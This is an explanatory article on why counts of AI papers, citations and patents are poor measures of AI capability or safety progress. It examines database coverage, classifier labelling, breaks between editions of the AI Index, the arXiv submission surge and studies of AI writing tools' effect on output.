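# Measuring AI progress by papers, citations and patents when publication volume is growing fast

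## Counting papers, citations and patents as a sign of progress

Bibliometrics measures research by counting published papers, their citations of earlier work, and patents. Governments, journalists and forecasters use these counts to judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing, and some use them to judge whether it is becoming safer. The counts have risen steeply, but they can rise without any AI system becoming more capable or safer. They also rise when more people write papers, when a database adds journals, and when AI tools make papers easier to produce.

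### What the counts record

Publication volume is the number of papers that appear in a given period. Three organisations publish widely used figures that bear on AI.

arXiv is the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. (A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without it.) It reports how many submissions it receives each month, in a series that goes back to 1991. Authors file AI papers mainly under the categories cs.AI, cs.LG (machine learning) and cs.CL (language processing), but the monthly total covers every field, astrophysics and number theory included. Taken alone, it is not an AI statistic at all.

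Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics. The *AI Index Report 2026* uses papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and identifies the computer-science papers about AI by running a program called the CSO Classifier on titles and abstracts.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, maintains a much larger collection, the Merged Academic Corpus, through its data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). According to ETO's *Documentation*, the corpus holds over 280 million articles from five sources. ETO removes duplicates, then identifies the AI papers using models it trained on arXiv's subject tags.

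A paper's citation count is the number of later papers that list it among their references. People use it to measure influence or, more boldly, quality. A patent count records legal claims to inventions, either applications or grants, and takes the longest of these figures to become complete. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes CSET's country data, includes a warning that recent years are incomplete, especially for patents.

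Counting papers, citations and patents is appealing because another year of data costs very little once the software exists. The data series are also long, whereas a benchmark (a fixed test of AI systems) stops being informative when models score near the top. The same counting rule can be applied to every country. ETO lists 459,932 English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author in China, 261,681 for the United States and 186,797 for India. CSET's *Counting AI Research* explains that policymakers want such figures to assess how innovative a country is or whether a funding programme had an effect.

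American articles in the same table average 33.9 citations against 22.3 for Chinese ones, so the ranking depends on the indicator. Missing country data also complicates the comparison. In Stanford HAI's data, the American share of AI publications fell by 3 percentage points in 2024, while the share with no known country jumped to 39.3%. Stanford HAI attributes that jump to changes in the catalogue's metadata, so some of the American decline may be due to how publications were recorded.

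### Effort, output and progress

Research effort is the money, computing power and researchers' time that go into research. Research output is the documents it produces, such as papers and patents. Progress is a change in what people know or can do. AI progress comes in two kinds. Capability progress is growth in what AI systems can do, such as completing harder programming tasks. Safety progress is growth in how reliably they avoid causing harm, including when somebody tries to misuse them. A new model can write much better code than its predecessor without being any harder to misuse.

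Although papers are a research output, counting them measures effort more than progress. Ten new doctoral students in image recognition will publish a few dozen papers between them whether or not image recognition gets much better, because their degrees and jobs depend on it. For this reason, CSET treats the count as an indicator of "interest or focus" in a research area.

Pinski and Narin wrote in 1976 that the number of publications "is a measure of total activity only". *Empirical analysis of recent temporal dynamics of research fields* (2022), a study of publication counts in chemistry, quotes this but argues that more papers in a field indicate more knowledge, because modern researchers publish their findings in peer-reviewed journals. That assumption is reasonable where nearly all findings are published and the average paper contains about as much knowledge as it used to.

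AI falls far short of the first condition. Industry produced 91.6% of the notable AI models of 2025 on a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, and academia produced one model. Yet Stanford HAI found that academia wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry wrote 11.5%. The companies with the most capable systems also increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. A large gain in capability at one of these companies can have almost no effect on the number of papers.

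*The Multidimensional Assessment of Scholarly Research Impact* (2014) describes the usual remedy in research evaluation, treating every quantitative measure as partial and checking whether several converge. CSET has tried a version of this for AI. Its analysts compared publication trends with benchmark scores in re-identification (recognising the same person or object in different images), speaker recognition and image synthesis to see whether fast research growth was producing better performance. The AI Index also keeps the two measures separate, with publications in the chapter on research and development and benchmark results in their own chapter.

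### How fast the counts are growing

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports arXiv's own counts of 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), but October has one more day than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. In the AI Index, AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. Narrower topics have grown faster. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that papers on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, though such a large percentage is easy to reach when a topic starts with very few papers.

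These figures cover different lengths of time, so comparing them takes a common unit. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If something grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *T* years it is (1 + *g*)^*T* times its starting size. Set that equal to 2 and solve:

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. arXiv received 2.084 times as many submissions in 2024 as in 2016. The eighth root of 2.084 is 1.096, so submissions grew by an average of 9.6% a year over those eight years. Since ln 1.096 is about 0.092, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by 0.092, or roughly seven and a half years.

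| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv submissions, all fields | Sept 2016 to Sept 2024 | 9.6% | 7.6 years |
| arXiv submissions, all fields | Sept 2024 to Sept 2026 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| AI publications in computer science | 2013 to 2024 | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| Papers on large language models | 2019 to 2024 | 58% | 1.5 years |

Growth at arXiv sped up abruptly after 2024, and Boboris names AI tools as one of the drivers. The AI Index series stops before most of that surge. Its last year, 2024, shows growth of only 6.3%, a rate at which volume would double about every 11 years. The slowdown may be partly real and partly a result of lag, since databases take time to add the latest papers and tend to undercount the most recent year.

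### Four ways for a count to rise

One can split any count of AI papers into four factors:

papers counted = distinct results × papers per result × coverage × labelling rate

Distinct results are separate findings, such as a new training method or a theorem. Papers per result is the total number of papers divided by the number of distinct results. It rises when a team splits one finding across two papers, when five groups publish the same idea in the same month, or when somebody generates a paper with no finding. The product of these two factors is the total number of papers written. Coverage is the share of those papers that a database contains. The labelling rate is the share of papers in the database that a rule or classifier marks as AI.

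The identity holds by construction. Written out as fractions, it is

results × (papers written / results) × (papers in database / papers written) × (papers marked AI / papers in database)

and everything cancels except the papers marked AI. This is bookkeeping. It makes no claim about the world, and nobody can use it to find out how many results there were. What it does is force anyone who cites a rising count to say which factor they think rose.

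The AI Index supplies one of the factors directly. Its 258,000 AI publications made up 40.9% of the computer-science publications in OpenAlex in 2024, which implies about 631,000 such publications in the database and a labelling rate of 0.409. Even this visible factor is ambiguous. It goes up when computer scientists move into AI, and it also goes up when a new version of the classifier recognises more topics as AI. (With all of computer science as the starting pool, the "distinct results" are those of all computer science as well. Someone who starts from true AI papers only has to redefine the labelling rate as papers marked divided by true AI papers in the database, and that ratio exceeds 1 if the classifier lets in too many strays.)

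Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates of the four factors add up to the growth rate of the count. This is exact for continuously compounded rates, calculated as the logarithm of the ratio of the later figure to the earlier one, divided by the number of years. It is a good approximation for small yearly percentages.

The AI Index count grew by 8.4% a year, continuously compounded. Suppose that results grew by 5% a year, papers per result by 1%, coverage by 1% and the labelling rate by 1.4%. These rates add up to 8.4%, and the number of results per year would rise by about 70% in eleven years. The rates would also add up to 8.4% if results did not grow at all, but papers per result grew by 4%, coverage by 2% and the labelling rate by 2.4%. Both sets of numbers are invented, and both fit the published totals exactly.

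The same goes for arXiv, where the labelling rate is 1 because the total includes every category. Monthly totals nearly doubled from 2024 to 2026, and they could look the same whether researchers produced twice as many results, published the same results in twice as many papers, or posted twice as large a share of their papers on arXiv. Each of these three factors could also have risen by a quarter, since 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is 1.95.

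A factor that stays constant doesn't affect a growth rate. For example, a database that holds 60% of all papers every year undercounts them but still shows the right trend. Coverage and labelling both change over time, however, which distorts the growth rate. They also differ enough between databases that the totals disagree. Auditors can check coverage by searching a database for papers they know exist, and labelling by reading a sample of what the classifier marked. The number of papers per result is much harder to check, because somebody has to decide when two papers report the same result.

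### Volume and the range of ideas

Nobody has counted the distinct results in the literature, but the variety of concepts in a body of papers can be measured independently of the number of papers. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, took the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine and split them into phrases at punctuation and at general words like "study" or "effect". She kept only the last three words of longer phrases, so that every variety of "scanning tunneling microscopy" counts as one concept. She then drew batches of 10,000 phrases, from about 3,000 articles each, and counted the different phrases in each batch. That number is the cognitive extent. A batch with 8,000 different phrases covers a wider range of concepts than one with 5,000.

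Publication volume in the three fields doubled every 12 to 19 years and grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold over the whole period, while cognitive extent grew only "within a factor of few". The OECD essay *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science* extends the method to the entire Web of Science, a large citation database, from 1900 to 2020. The number of papers grew exponentially, while cognitive extent grew roughly linearly and slowed from 2004 onwards, even as the number of papers kept rising. Computer science was one of the fields where cognitive extent was still growing, but slowly. In 2019 China published more papers than any other country, but equal-sized batches of its papers covered fewer concepts than batches from the United States, Germany or France.

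The contrast between exponential growth in papers and linear growth in the extent is weaker evidence than it seems. The extent counts the different phrases in a batch of 10,000, so it cannot exceed 10,000 and could never have kept up with a thousandfold rise in papers. It also measures variety per 3,000 articles, and the total number of concepts in the literature may have grown much faster. Periods when the two measures moved differently are more convincing. American physics journals published a fifth as many papers during the Second World War, but the extent did not shrink. The extent grew fastest in the 1970s, when the journals' output was flat.

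A wider range of research topics doesn't necessarily mean more progress either. The OECD essay allows that concentrating on existing problems may solve them sooner, though perhaps with fewer new ideas later on. AI seems to be an example. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts AI papers into 150 topics and finds that research spread more evenly across them until around 2012, then became more concentrated again. It links this change to the rise of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). The timing is less certain than this suggests, because the three measures of diversity in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) do not all change direction at the same time. Still, AI systems learned to recognise images, hold conversations and write software while research was becoming more concentrated, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the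 range of topics were a good measure of progress.

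## Why databases disagree on how many AI papers there are

The AI Index reports that AI publications grew by only 6.3% from 2023 to 2024. *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) found that arXiv papers listed under cs.AI grew by about 47% a year from January 2022 to November 2025.

Both figures can be right because the cs.AI count covers one label on one server, while the AI Index counts journal articles, conference papers, books and preprints from all of computer science. Stanford HAI found only about 62,500 of its 258,000 AI publications for 2024 in preprint repositories such as arXiv. If those repository papers grew by 24% that year, the average rate for all of computer science on arXiv, they would account for about 12,000 of the 15,000 extra publications in the AI Index, and everything else would have grown by less than 2%.

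### How a paper gets into a count

Databases report different numbers of AI papers because they index different sets of publications. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) pooled three databases and found 1.73 million English-language AI articles from the 2010s. Microsoft Academic Graph, the forerunner of OpenAlex, held 90% of them, Dimensions held 65% and the Web of Science held 48%. Switching from the Web of Science to Microsoft Academic Graph would therefore have nearly doubled an analyst's count of AI papers, with no change in the number published.

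Databases also differ in the languages and subjects they cover. The AI Index covers English-language computer science, so it leaves out a paper on spotting tumours with a neural network if the catalogue files it under medicine. CSET's corpus includes AI papers from any discipline, but its classifier needs an English title or abstract, and ETO warns that it has lost access to many Chinese journals.

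The same work often exists as a preprint, a conference paper and a longer journal article, which a database can count as one paper or three. ETO compares records on six fields: title, abstract, reference list, DOI (a permanent identifier), year and authors' surnames. It merges two records if at least two fields match, unless the only matches are year and surnames. It also merges records from the same year if their text is almost identical. A paper can still count twice if its title, abstract and references all changed before publication. In 2020 CSET required three matching fields. The looser two-field rule merges more records, which lowers the count for old years as well as new ones.

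Merging also affects dates and venues. ETO gives a merged article its earliest year, so a preprint from December 2023 that a journal published in 2024 counts as a 2023 paper. If the sources name several venues, ETO keeps the one that comes last alphabetically, which partly determines the split between journals, conferences and preprints.

Next comes the decision about what is AI. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, ran four methods on the same 72.6 million publications:

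- Keyword search looks for 104 English and 35 Chinese terms in titles and abstracts.
- Fields of study compares a paper's text with descriptions of research fields drawn from Wikipedia. It marks the paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning is among the three closest subfields.
- The arXiv-trained classifier is CSET's own model, which learned from categories that authors chose and volunteer editors reviewed.
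- Research clusters groups papers by their citation links and marks a whole cluster as AI if most of its papers look like AI.

| Method | Papers marked as AI | Share of top AI conference papers found | Share with a Chinese affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 50% | 44% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 44% | 41% |
| arXiv-trained classifier | 2.71 million | 81% | 38% |
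| Research clusters | 1.73 million | 76% | 35% |

Two databases that report similar totals may include largely different papers. Fields of study and the arXiv-trained classifier produced almost the same total, but only 56% of the papers on each list were also on the other. Of the four methods, at least one labeled a paper as AI in five million cases, and all four did in about 595,000.

The conference column overstates how well the arXiv-trained classifier performs, because the classifier had seen many of those papers in training. The test also counts a measurement study of an anonymous online marketplace, presented at a conference on the web, as a missed AI paper, though leaving it out seems correct. Neither problem is likely to explain the gap between 44% and 81%.

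*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses the OECD AI Policy Observatory's rule, which counts a paper if OpenAlex tags it as artificial intelligence or machine learning. A paper on speech recognition or computer vision needs one of those two tags as well. The study describes the result as conservative and high-confidence, but that is doubtful. Murdick and colleagues found that an earlier version of the rule, based on Microsoft's categories, had marked 2.69 million articles as AI, and only 32% of them were on CSET's list. Differences in language and period may explain some of the mismatch, but a strict rule should not produce a longer list than CSET's.

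Stanford HAI uses the CSO Classifier, which labels papers using a map of 15,000 computer-science topics, including recent ones such as large language models and prompt engineering. It finds exact topic names in a paper's title and abstract, adds related topics by comparing word meanings, then discards outliers and adds the broader areas the topics belong to.

A database can also count the same paper more than once. Authors may list an arXiv paper in several categories, and Contaldi counts cross-listed papers in each of them. In September 2026 there were 6,008 papers in cs.AI, 5,730 in cs.LG and 2,880 in cs.CL. These add up to 14,618, but the number of different papers could be anywhere from 6,008 to 14,618.

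Topics in the AI Index overlap in the same way, so one publication can have several topic labels. Stanford HAI puts machine learning at 37% of AI research in 2024, but its chart shows 195,890 machine-learning publications, which is 76% of the 258,000 total. The 37% is machine learning's share of all the topic labels in the chart, which add up to about 529,000.

Finally, some records reach databases late. ETO's rule of thumb is that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. Even a small shortfall can change a growth rate. If AI publications grew by 9% in 2024, but the database was 2.5% less complete for 2024 than for 2023 (an invented figure), the reported growth would be 6.3%.

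### The same year in different editions

Stanford HAI has rebuilt the publication data for its AI Index several times. The *2021 AI Index Report* used Scopus for peer-reviewed papers, Microsoft Academic Graph for journals and conferences, and arXiv for preprints. Its Scopus figures did not match those in earlier editions because they came from an entirely new set of publications. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* used CSET's corpus, with a new keyword search for Chinese-language papers. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* also used CSET, which had since changed both its sources and its methods. Since 2025 the data have come from OpenAlex.

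The 2023 and 2024 editions can be compared directly, since they cover many of the same years.

| Count | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| All AI publications, 2010 | about 200,000 | about 88,000 |
| All AI publications, 2021 | 496,010 | about 240,000 |
| AI journal articles, 2021 | about 293,000 | about 223,000 |
| AI conference papers, 2021 | 85,094 | 31,629 |
| Trend in conference papers | 20% below the 2019 peak by 2021 | up 39% from 2020 to 2021 |

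(The 2024 edition's figures for all publications and journal articles in 2021 follow from its 2022 totals and the growth rates printed with them.)

From one edition to the next, Stanford HAI's AI Index cut its count of 2021 AI publications by more than half, and its trend for conference papers changed from decline to rapid growth. The footnote on the change understates this, describing the new numbers as differing "slightly" from the old ones.

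Some of the papers that dropped out of the count were Chinese research. The corpus behind the 2023 edition included China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese database. The later source list in CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* omits it, along with Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph. But in tests by Schoeberl and colleagues on the older corpus, only 16% to 26% of the AI papers had a Chinese title or abstract, depending on the method, so losing all of them would not halve the count. Those tests excluded papers without citation links, though, and Chinese papers may be more common among those.

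The preprint count also fell, from about 65,000 repository papers for 2021 in the 2023 edition to about 5,000 preprints for 2022 in the 2024 edition. Researchers were still posting preprints, so when CSET revised its corpus, it probably filed most of them under the journal or conference that later published them, or lost them in some other way. The published figures do not show how much of the total fall came from changes in sources, merging or labelling.

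The move to OpenAlex left a less visible break. The 2024 edition reported 242,290 AI publications in 2022, and the 2026 edition implies about 243,000 in 2023. Joining the two series would suggest that AI research barely grew that year. The figures are close only by coincidence, because the 2024 edition drew on English and Chinese papers in CSET's corpus, while the 2026 edition drew on English-language computer science publications in OpenAlex.

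Growth rates differ much less between databases than totals do. Between the first and last years that each edition covers, AI publications grew by about 8.6% a year in the 2023 edition, 8.8% in the 2024 edition and 8.8% in the 2026 edition. The databases share many of their records, so this agreement is not fully independent evidence. Still, about 9% a year is a reasonable figure for growth in the broad AI literature up to 2024, whereas there is no comparable figure for the total number of papers.

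Charts that republish these data have the same breaks. In October 2025, Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described CSET's series as covering English- and Chinese-language work. By April 2026, Our World in Data described the updated series as covering only papers with an English title or abstract, so the two versions of the chart should not be joined into one series.

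### When authors change their habits

arXiv's coverage rises whenever more authors choose to post there, and this probably happened on a large scale in the 2010s. AI papers began to appear on arXiv only around 2010. Stanford HAI counted 5,478 papers in seven AI-related arXiv categories in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020, more than six times as many. In the CSET data of the 2023 edition, AI journal articles grew only about 2.3 times from 2015 to 2021. Much of the difference is due to subject, since arXiv's AI papers lean towards machine learning, and machine-learning papers in the same data roughly quadrupled. That still leaves a factor of about 1.6, and the likeliest explanation is that more authors had started to post their papers. The factor is rough, because it compares two databases with different labels. It may also be too low, because CSET's corpus contains arXiv and so picks up some of the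 same adoption.

An analyst can measure arXiv adoption more directly by taking a conference's published programme each year and checking how many of its papers are on arXiv. That share also shows how much more the arXiv count could grow through adoption alone. If authors post 20% of their papers, adoption could still multiply the count by five, but if they already post 80%, it can add at most another 25%. Adoption therefore explains arXiv's growth in the 2010s better than its growth today, at least in machine learning, where posting preprints has become normal.

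Relabelling, where researchers describe the same kind of work with a new term, is harder to catch. A statistician who wrote about "regression" in 2012 may call the same work "machine learning" in 2022 because the phrase attracts readers and grants. Keyword searches and the CSO Classifier will both pick up the new wording. CSET's classifier is also vulnerable because it was trained on the categories that authors choose on arXiv. If authors begin to file operations research under cs.AI, a retrained model will classify similar papers elsewhere as AI.

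Murdick and colleagues see a strength in a definition of AI that follows the judgement of thousands of researchers, because AI changes quickly and a keyword list goes out of date. They are right if the question is what researchers now regard as AI. But such a definition is a problem for measuring growth, because what counts as AI changes over the period being measured.

Nobody seems to have measured how much relabelling there is, but differences in growth between arXiv categories may be a sign of it. From January 2022 to November 2025, cs.AI grew more than fourfold, while cs.LG, the machine-learning category, nearly doubled. Research may have moved towards chatbots and agents, which fit cs.AI well. Authors may also have begun adding cs.AI to papers they would once have listed only in other categories. Both probably happened, and the counts don't show how much each contributed. Reference lists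 might help distinguish them, because a relabelled paper will usually still cite the literature of its old field.

### Corrections and their limits

The easiest correction is to run one version of one classifier over every year, and to recalculate the whole series whenever the classifier changes. Stanford HAI does this within each edition. ETO publishes its subject labels for individual papers in OpenAlex, so an analyst can keep the database fixed and change only the classifier.

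A classifier that never changes can still be better at recognising AI papers from some years than from others. Murdick and colleagues compared CSET's 2020 model with the alternatives, including keywords, on a measure that combines missed papers and false alarms. The model's lead was 88% for papers from 2010 to 2014 and 47% for papers from 2015 to 2019. If the alternatives did worse on the older papers because they missed more of them, they would have overstated growth.

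Analysts can hold coverage fixed by following the same venues over time. In an invented example, a database lists 10,000 AI papers for 2020 and 20,000 for 2024. Of the 2024 papers, 14,000 come from venues the database already covered in 2020, 5,000 from older journals it added later, and 1,000 from journals founded after 2020. Those older journals had published 4,000 AI papers in 2020, which the database did not hold at the time.

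| Method | 2020 | 2024 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as first published | 10,000 | 20,000 | 18.9% |
| Only venues covered in both years | 10,000 | 14,000 | 8.8% |
| All venues, with the missing 2020 papers added | 14,000 | 20,000 | 9.3% |

The third row is the best estimate. The literature grew by a factor of 1.43, and the database's coverage rose from 71% to 100%, a factor of 1.4. Their product is the doubling in the first row, so nearly half of the apparent growth (measured in logarithms) came from increased coverage. The fixed panel in the second row comes close to the best estimate but misses newly founded journals. A fixed panel is often the only option, since adding the missing papers requires access to the old issues.

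In real data, counting papers from a fixed set of venues can raise the measured growth rate. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts every paper at five leading AI conferences, so its totals depend little on how databases index or label papers. The number rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, or about 26% a year, three times the rate in the AI Index. One of the five conferences, IJCAI, was not held in 2014. If it had been held and had published 500 papers, growth would have been about 22% a year.

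So the literature at the centre of the field did expand, and faster than the broad counts suggest. But the panel is biased too, because it consists of today's leading conferences, and choosing them in hindsight favours venues that grew. Conferences also grow when organisers accept more papers or authors move their work from other venues.

Another approach is to measure each field's share of all papers. Because arXiv as a whole doubled every six years up to 2018, *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) divides the number of papers in each field by the number of arXiv papers from the same year. This removes any growth that raises every field in the same proportion. In the Scopus data of Stanford HAI's 2021 edition, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew almost twelvefold from 2000 to 2019, but their share of all peer-reviewed papers rose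 from 0.82% to 3.8%, a factor of 4.6. The remaining factor of about 2.6 was growth in the scientific literature as a whole.

Using a field's share of papers doesn't help when fields adopt a database at different times. Singh and colleagues read their arXiv data as showing that research interests moved from high-energy physics to computer science over thirty years. Part of that shift must have come from computer scientists adopting arXiv later than physicists, who had used it since 1991. AI's share of arXiv would also fall if mathematicians posted twice as many papers, even if AI research carried on as before. Singh and colleagues also found that fields rise and then decline along a common curve, but this is weak evidence about AI because they included only fields whose share had peaked at least three years before the data ended.

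Leaving out the latest year, or the latest two as CSET does, avoids the undercount caused by indexing lag. This loses little information when growth is steady, but it loses a lot now, because arXiv submissions accelerated after 2024 and careful users of the bibliographic databases would leave out those years. arXiv's monthly totals can be used without this wait, so they are the earliest evidence of the acceleration, despite their other faults.

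## How AI writing tools changed the number of papers

AI writing tools are an obvious possible cause of the surge in arXiv submissions after 2024, but AI research was also expanding quickly, and monthly totals can't separate the two effects.

### Two breaks in the arXiv record

Contaldi separates them by asking when growth changed pace and in which fields. The study fits a log-linear trend to monthly counts from 2010 onwards. This is a straight line through the logarithms of the counts, so steady percentage growth appears as a constant slope:

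ln N(t) = a + b·t + Σ cⱼ·max(0, t − τⱼ) + seasonal terms + weekday term + error

N(t) is the number of papers in month t, and b sets the basic growth rate. At each date τⱼ the slope changes by cⱼ. The seasonal terms give each calendar month its own level, and the weekday term adjusts for the number of working days in the month. Contaldi fixes two of the dates, April 2020 and April 2021, to account for the pandemic, then searches month by month for further breaks.

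Extra breaks always improve the fit a little, so the study scores each version with the Bayesian information criterion, n ln(RSS/n) + p ln n, where RSS is the sum of the squared errors, n is the number of months and p is the number of adjustable parameters. Lower scores are better, and a new break lowers the score only if it reduces the errors enough to outweigh the penalty for its added parameters. One extra break lowers the score by 83, and a second lowers it by another 41. The earlier break falls in mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, and may just be the recovery from a dip after the pandemic. The later one falls between December 2025 and February 2026, and stays there when Contaldi leaves out the record month of September 2026.

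The two breaks come from different fields. The non-computing rows of this table exclude every paper with a computer-science label, so they leave out machine-learning papers cross-listed under other fields.

| Group | Growth per year, Jan 2022 to Nov 2025 | Distance from that trend, Dec 2025 to Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cs.AI | 46.6% | −4.9% |
| cs.CL | 44.1% | −21.0% |
| All computer science | 24.2% | +5.5% |
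| Everything else | 8.1% | +17.1% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | +26.5% |
| Statistics | 10.0% | +26.1% |
| Condensed matter physics | 5.7% | +12.3% |
| Astrophysics | 7.5% | +8.8% |
| Quantitative biology | 13.9% | −12.0% |

Until late 2025, the acceleration in the number of papers came from computer science, while other fields grew at roughly their historical rate. Growth in those fields then rose sharply, and they posted 28,041 extra papers in the first nine months of 2026, including 13,726 in mathematics.

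Contaldi links the later break to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because developers released several capable ones in the last quarter of 2025. Output grew most in fields where a researcher can finish a paper at a desk. These were not the fields where the largest share of researchers used AI. In the one survey available, adoption of a popular coding agent was highest among economists and social scientists and lowest among mathematicians.

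High-energy physics allows a closer comparison because its theorists and experimenters share conferences, funders and publishing habits. Growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. But both were about 15% above their own earlier trends. Contaldi calls that measure inconclusive because the experimental trend is nearly flat and noisy.

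The lack of a new break in cs.AI and cs.CL is less informative than the break in mathematics. The number of cs.AI papers had been growing so fast that it could rise another 43% in 2026 and still fall short of the trend. The Decoder also reported that in late 2025 arXiv began to require review articles and position papers in computer science, but not in other fields, to pass peer review elsewhere first. Moderators had faced a surge of review articles that were probably AI-generated. The rule may have kept out some of the papers that would have produced a break.

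Estimates of cs.AI's growth also conflict, for reasons that are unclear. Avasthi (2026), in a blog post criticising arXiv's new limits, repeats arXiv's statement that submissions to the category grew more than sixfold in two years. Contaldi's yearly rates compound to only a doubling. arXiv may have counted papers by their main category, or included submissions that moderators later moved or rejected.

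### Who wrote the extra mathematics papers

In September 2025 authors posted 3,945 mathematics papers without a computer-science label, and a year later they posted 8,203. Contaldi splits this growth with an identity:

papers = different authors × papers per author / authors per paper

Multiplying the number of authors by the average number of papers per author gives the total number of names on all the papers. Dividing that total by the average number of names per paper gives the number of papers.

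| Quantity | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different authors | 8,267 | 13,536 | 67% |
| Papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 | 18% |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 | 15% |

The 67% is the natural logarithm of 13,536/8,267 (0.493) divided by the natural logarithm of 8,203/3,945 (0.732). Smaller teams count towards growth because the same number of author names is then spread over more papers.

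This is good evidence that a handful of people did not cause the surge. It is much weaker evidence that more people are writing mathematics, because most mathematicians post only a few papers a year and don't appear in a typical month. If 10,000 mathematicians posted at random, averaging one paper every five months each, about 1,813 would appear in any given month. If they all doubled their output, about 3,297 would appear, and 86% of the growth would fall under "more authors" in the identity, although nobody had joined the field. Counting authors over a whole year would better distinguish growth in the number of authors from growth in each author's output.

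Prolific authors may also matter more than Contaldi suggests. The share of mathematics papers with at least one author on three or more papers that month rose from 7.8% to 23.5%. Contaldi attributes part of this rise to the larger sample, because random subsets of the 2026 papers, matched in size to the 2025 set, give only 10.8%. But these subsets leave out about half of each prolific author's papers, so they understate how concentrated output was. In the full data, papers with at least one of these prolific authors rose from about 308 to about 1,928, which is 38% of the total increase.

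The clearest change is in papers with a single author. Their share of mathematics papers stayed near 28.8% from 2022 until late 2025, then rose to 37.7% by September 2026. In condensed matter physics, it rose from 7.6% to 11.8%. Quantitative biology had 3.4% fewer papers in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but 44% more solo papers. Contaldi uses experimental particle physics as a control because the number of papers there had no break in trend in 2025 or 2026. The solo share had none either, and Contaldi notes that papers in that field report measurements made by collaborations.

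The study uses only paper counts and author lists, so it cannot identify which papers came from AI tools or judge their quality. Its evidence for an AI effect is the timing and the pattern across fields. Some other change that affected theoretical fields in early 2026 would produce the same evidence, though Contaldi knows of no candidate.

### Do individual researchers publish more?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tracked individual authors using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for the social sciences), and excluded core AI research. A detection program flagged abstracts that seemed to be written with AI help. The study counted each author as an adopter from the month of their first flagged abstract, then compared how adopters' output changed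 after that point with the output of similar non-adopters over time.

Researchers who adopted AI writing tools increased their output by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The estimated increase varied by group, from 24% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries who posted on arXiv to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions who posted on bioRxiv. This pattern makes sense if the tools save the most time for people who write in a second language.

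The trouble is the way the study dates adoption. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, show that the rule can produce a rise in output by itself. Suppose that the program marks each paper with probability p. A month with n papers then contains at least one marked paper with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper independently has a 15% chance of being flagged as AI-assisted, an author has a 15% chance of at least one flag in a month with one paper and a 48% chance in a month with four. Authors therefore tend to be counted as adopting AI tools in months when they publish more.

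The lasting bias comes from using the month before adoption as the baseline. By definition, that month contains no marked paper, and authors tend to post fewer papers in such months. If an author posts an average of μ papers a month at random (a Poisson distribution), and each paper has probability p of being marked, months without a marked paper average only μ(1 − p). Later months average μ again, so output appears to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p). With p at 0.15, that is an apparent increase of 18% even if the tool had no effect.

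Renault and colleagues then reran the analysis on real arXiv data, using rules that carry no information about AI use. Their replication with a proper detector gave an average increase of 0.36 log points, or 43%. Marking papers that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave 45%, and marking papers at random gave 35%. When they applied the detector to papers from 2020 to 2022, when nobody had ChatGPT, they still got 12%.

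In August 2026, Kusumegi's team replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that the bias is real but argued that it is too small to explain their result. They pointed out that a random rule is a fair comparison only if it marks papers as often as the detector does, because the rule's bias grows with the share of papers it marks. When they set the rule to the detector's rate of 14.7%, the detector still gave an increase about 13% larger than the rule did.

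Kusumegi and colleagues also tried designs that avoid the bias from the dating rule. In one, authors with marked papers in 2023 posted 17% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, whereas the same comparison on earlier data showed a 0.9% decrease. Another design added future adopters to the control group. The dating rule makes their baseline months slow too, so the bias cancels, and the estimated increase fell to 7%. The researchers regard this as a lower bound, because future adopters narrow the gap if their own output later rises.

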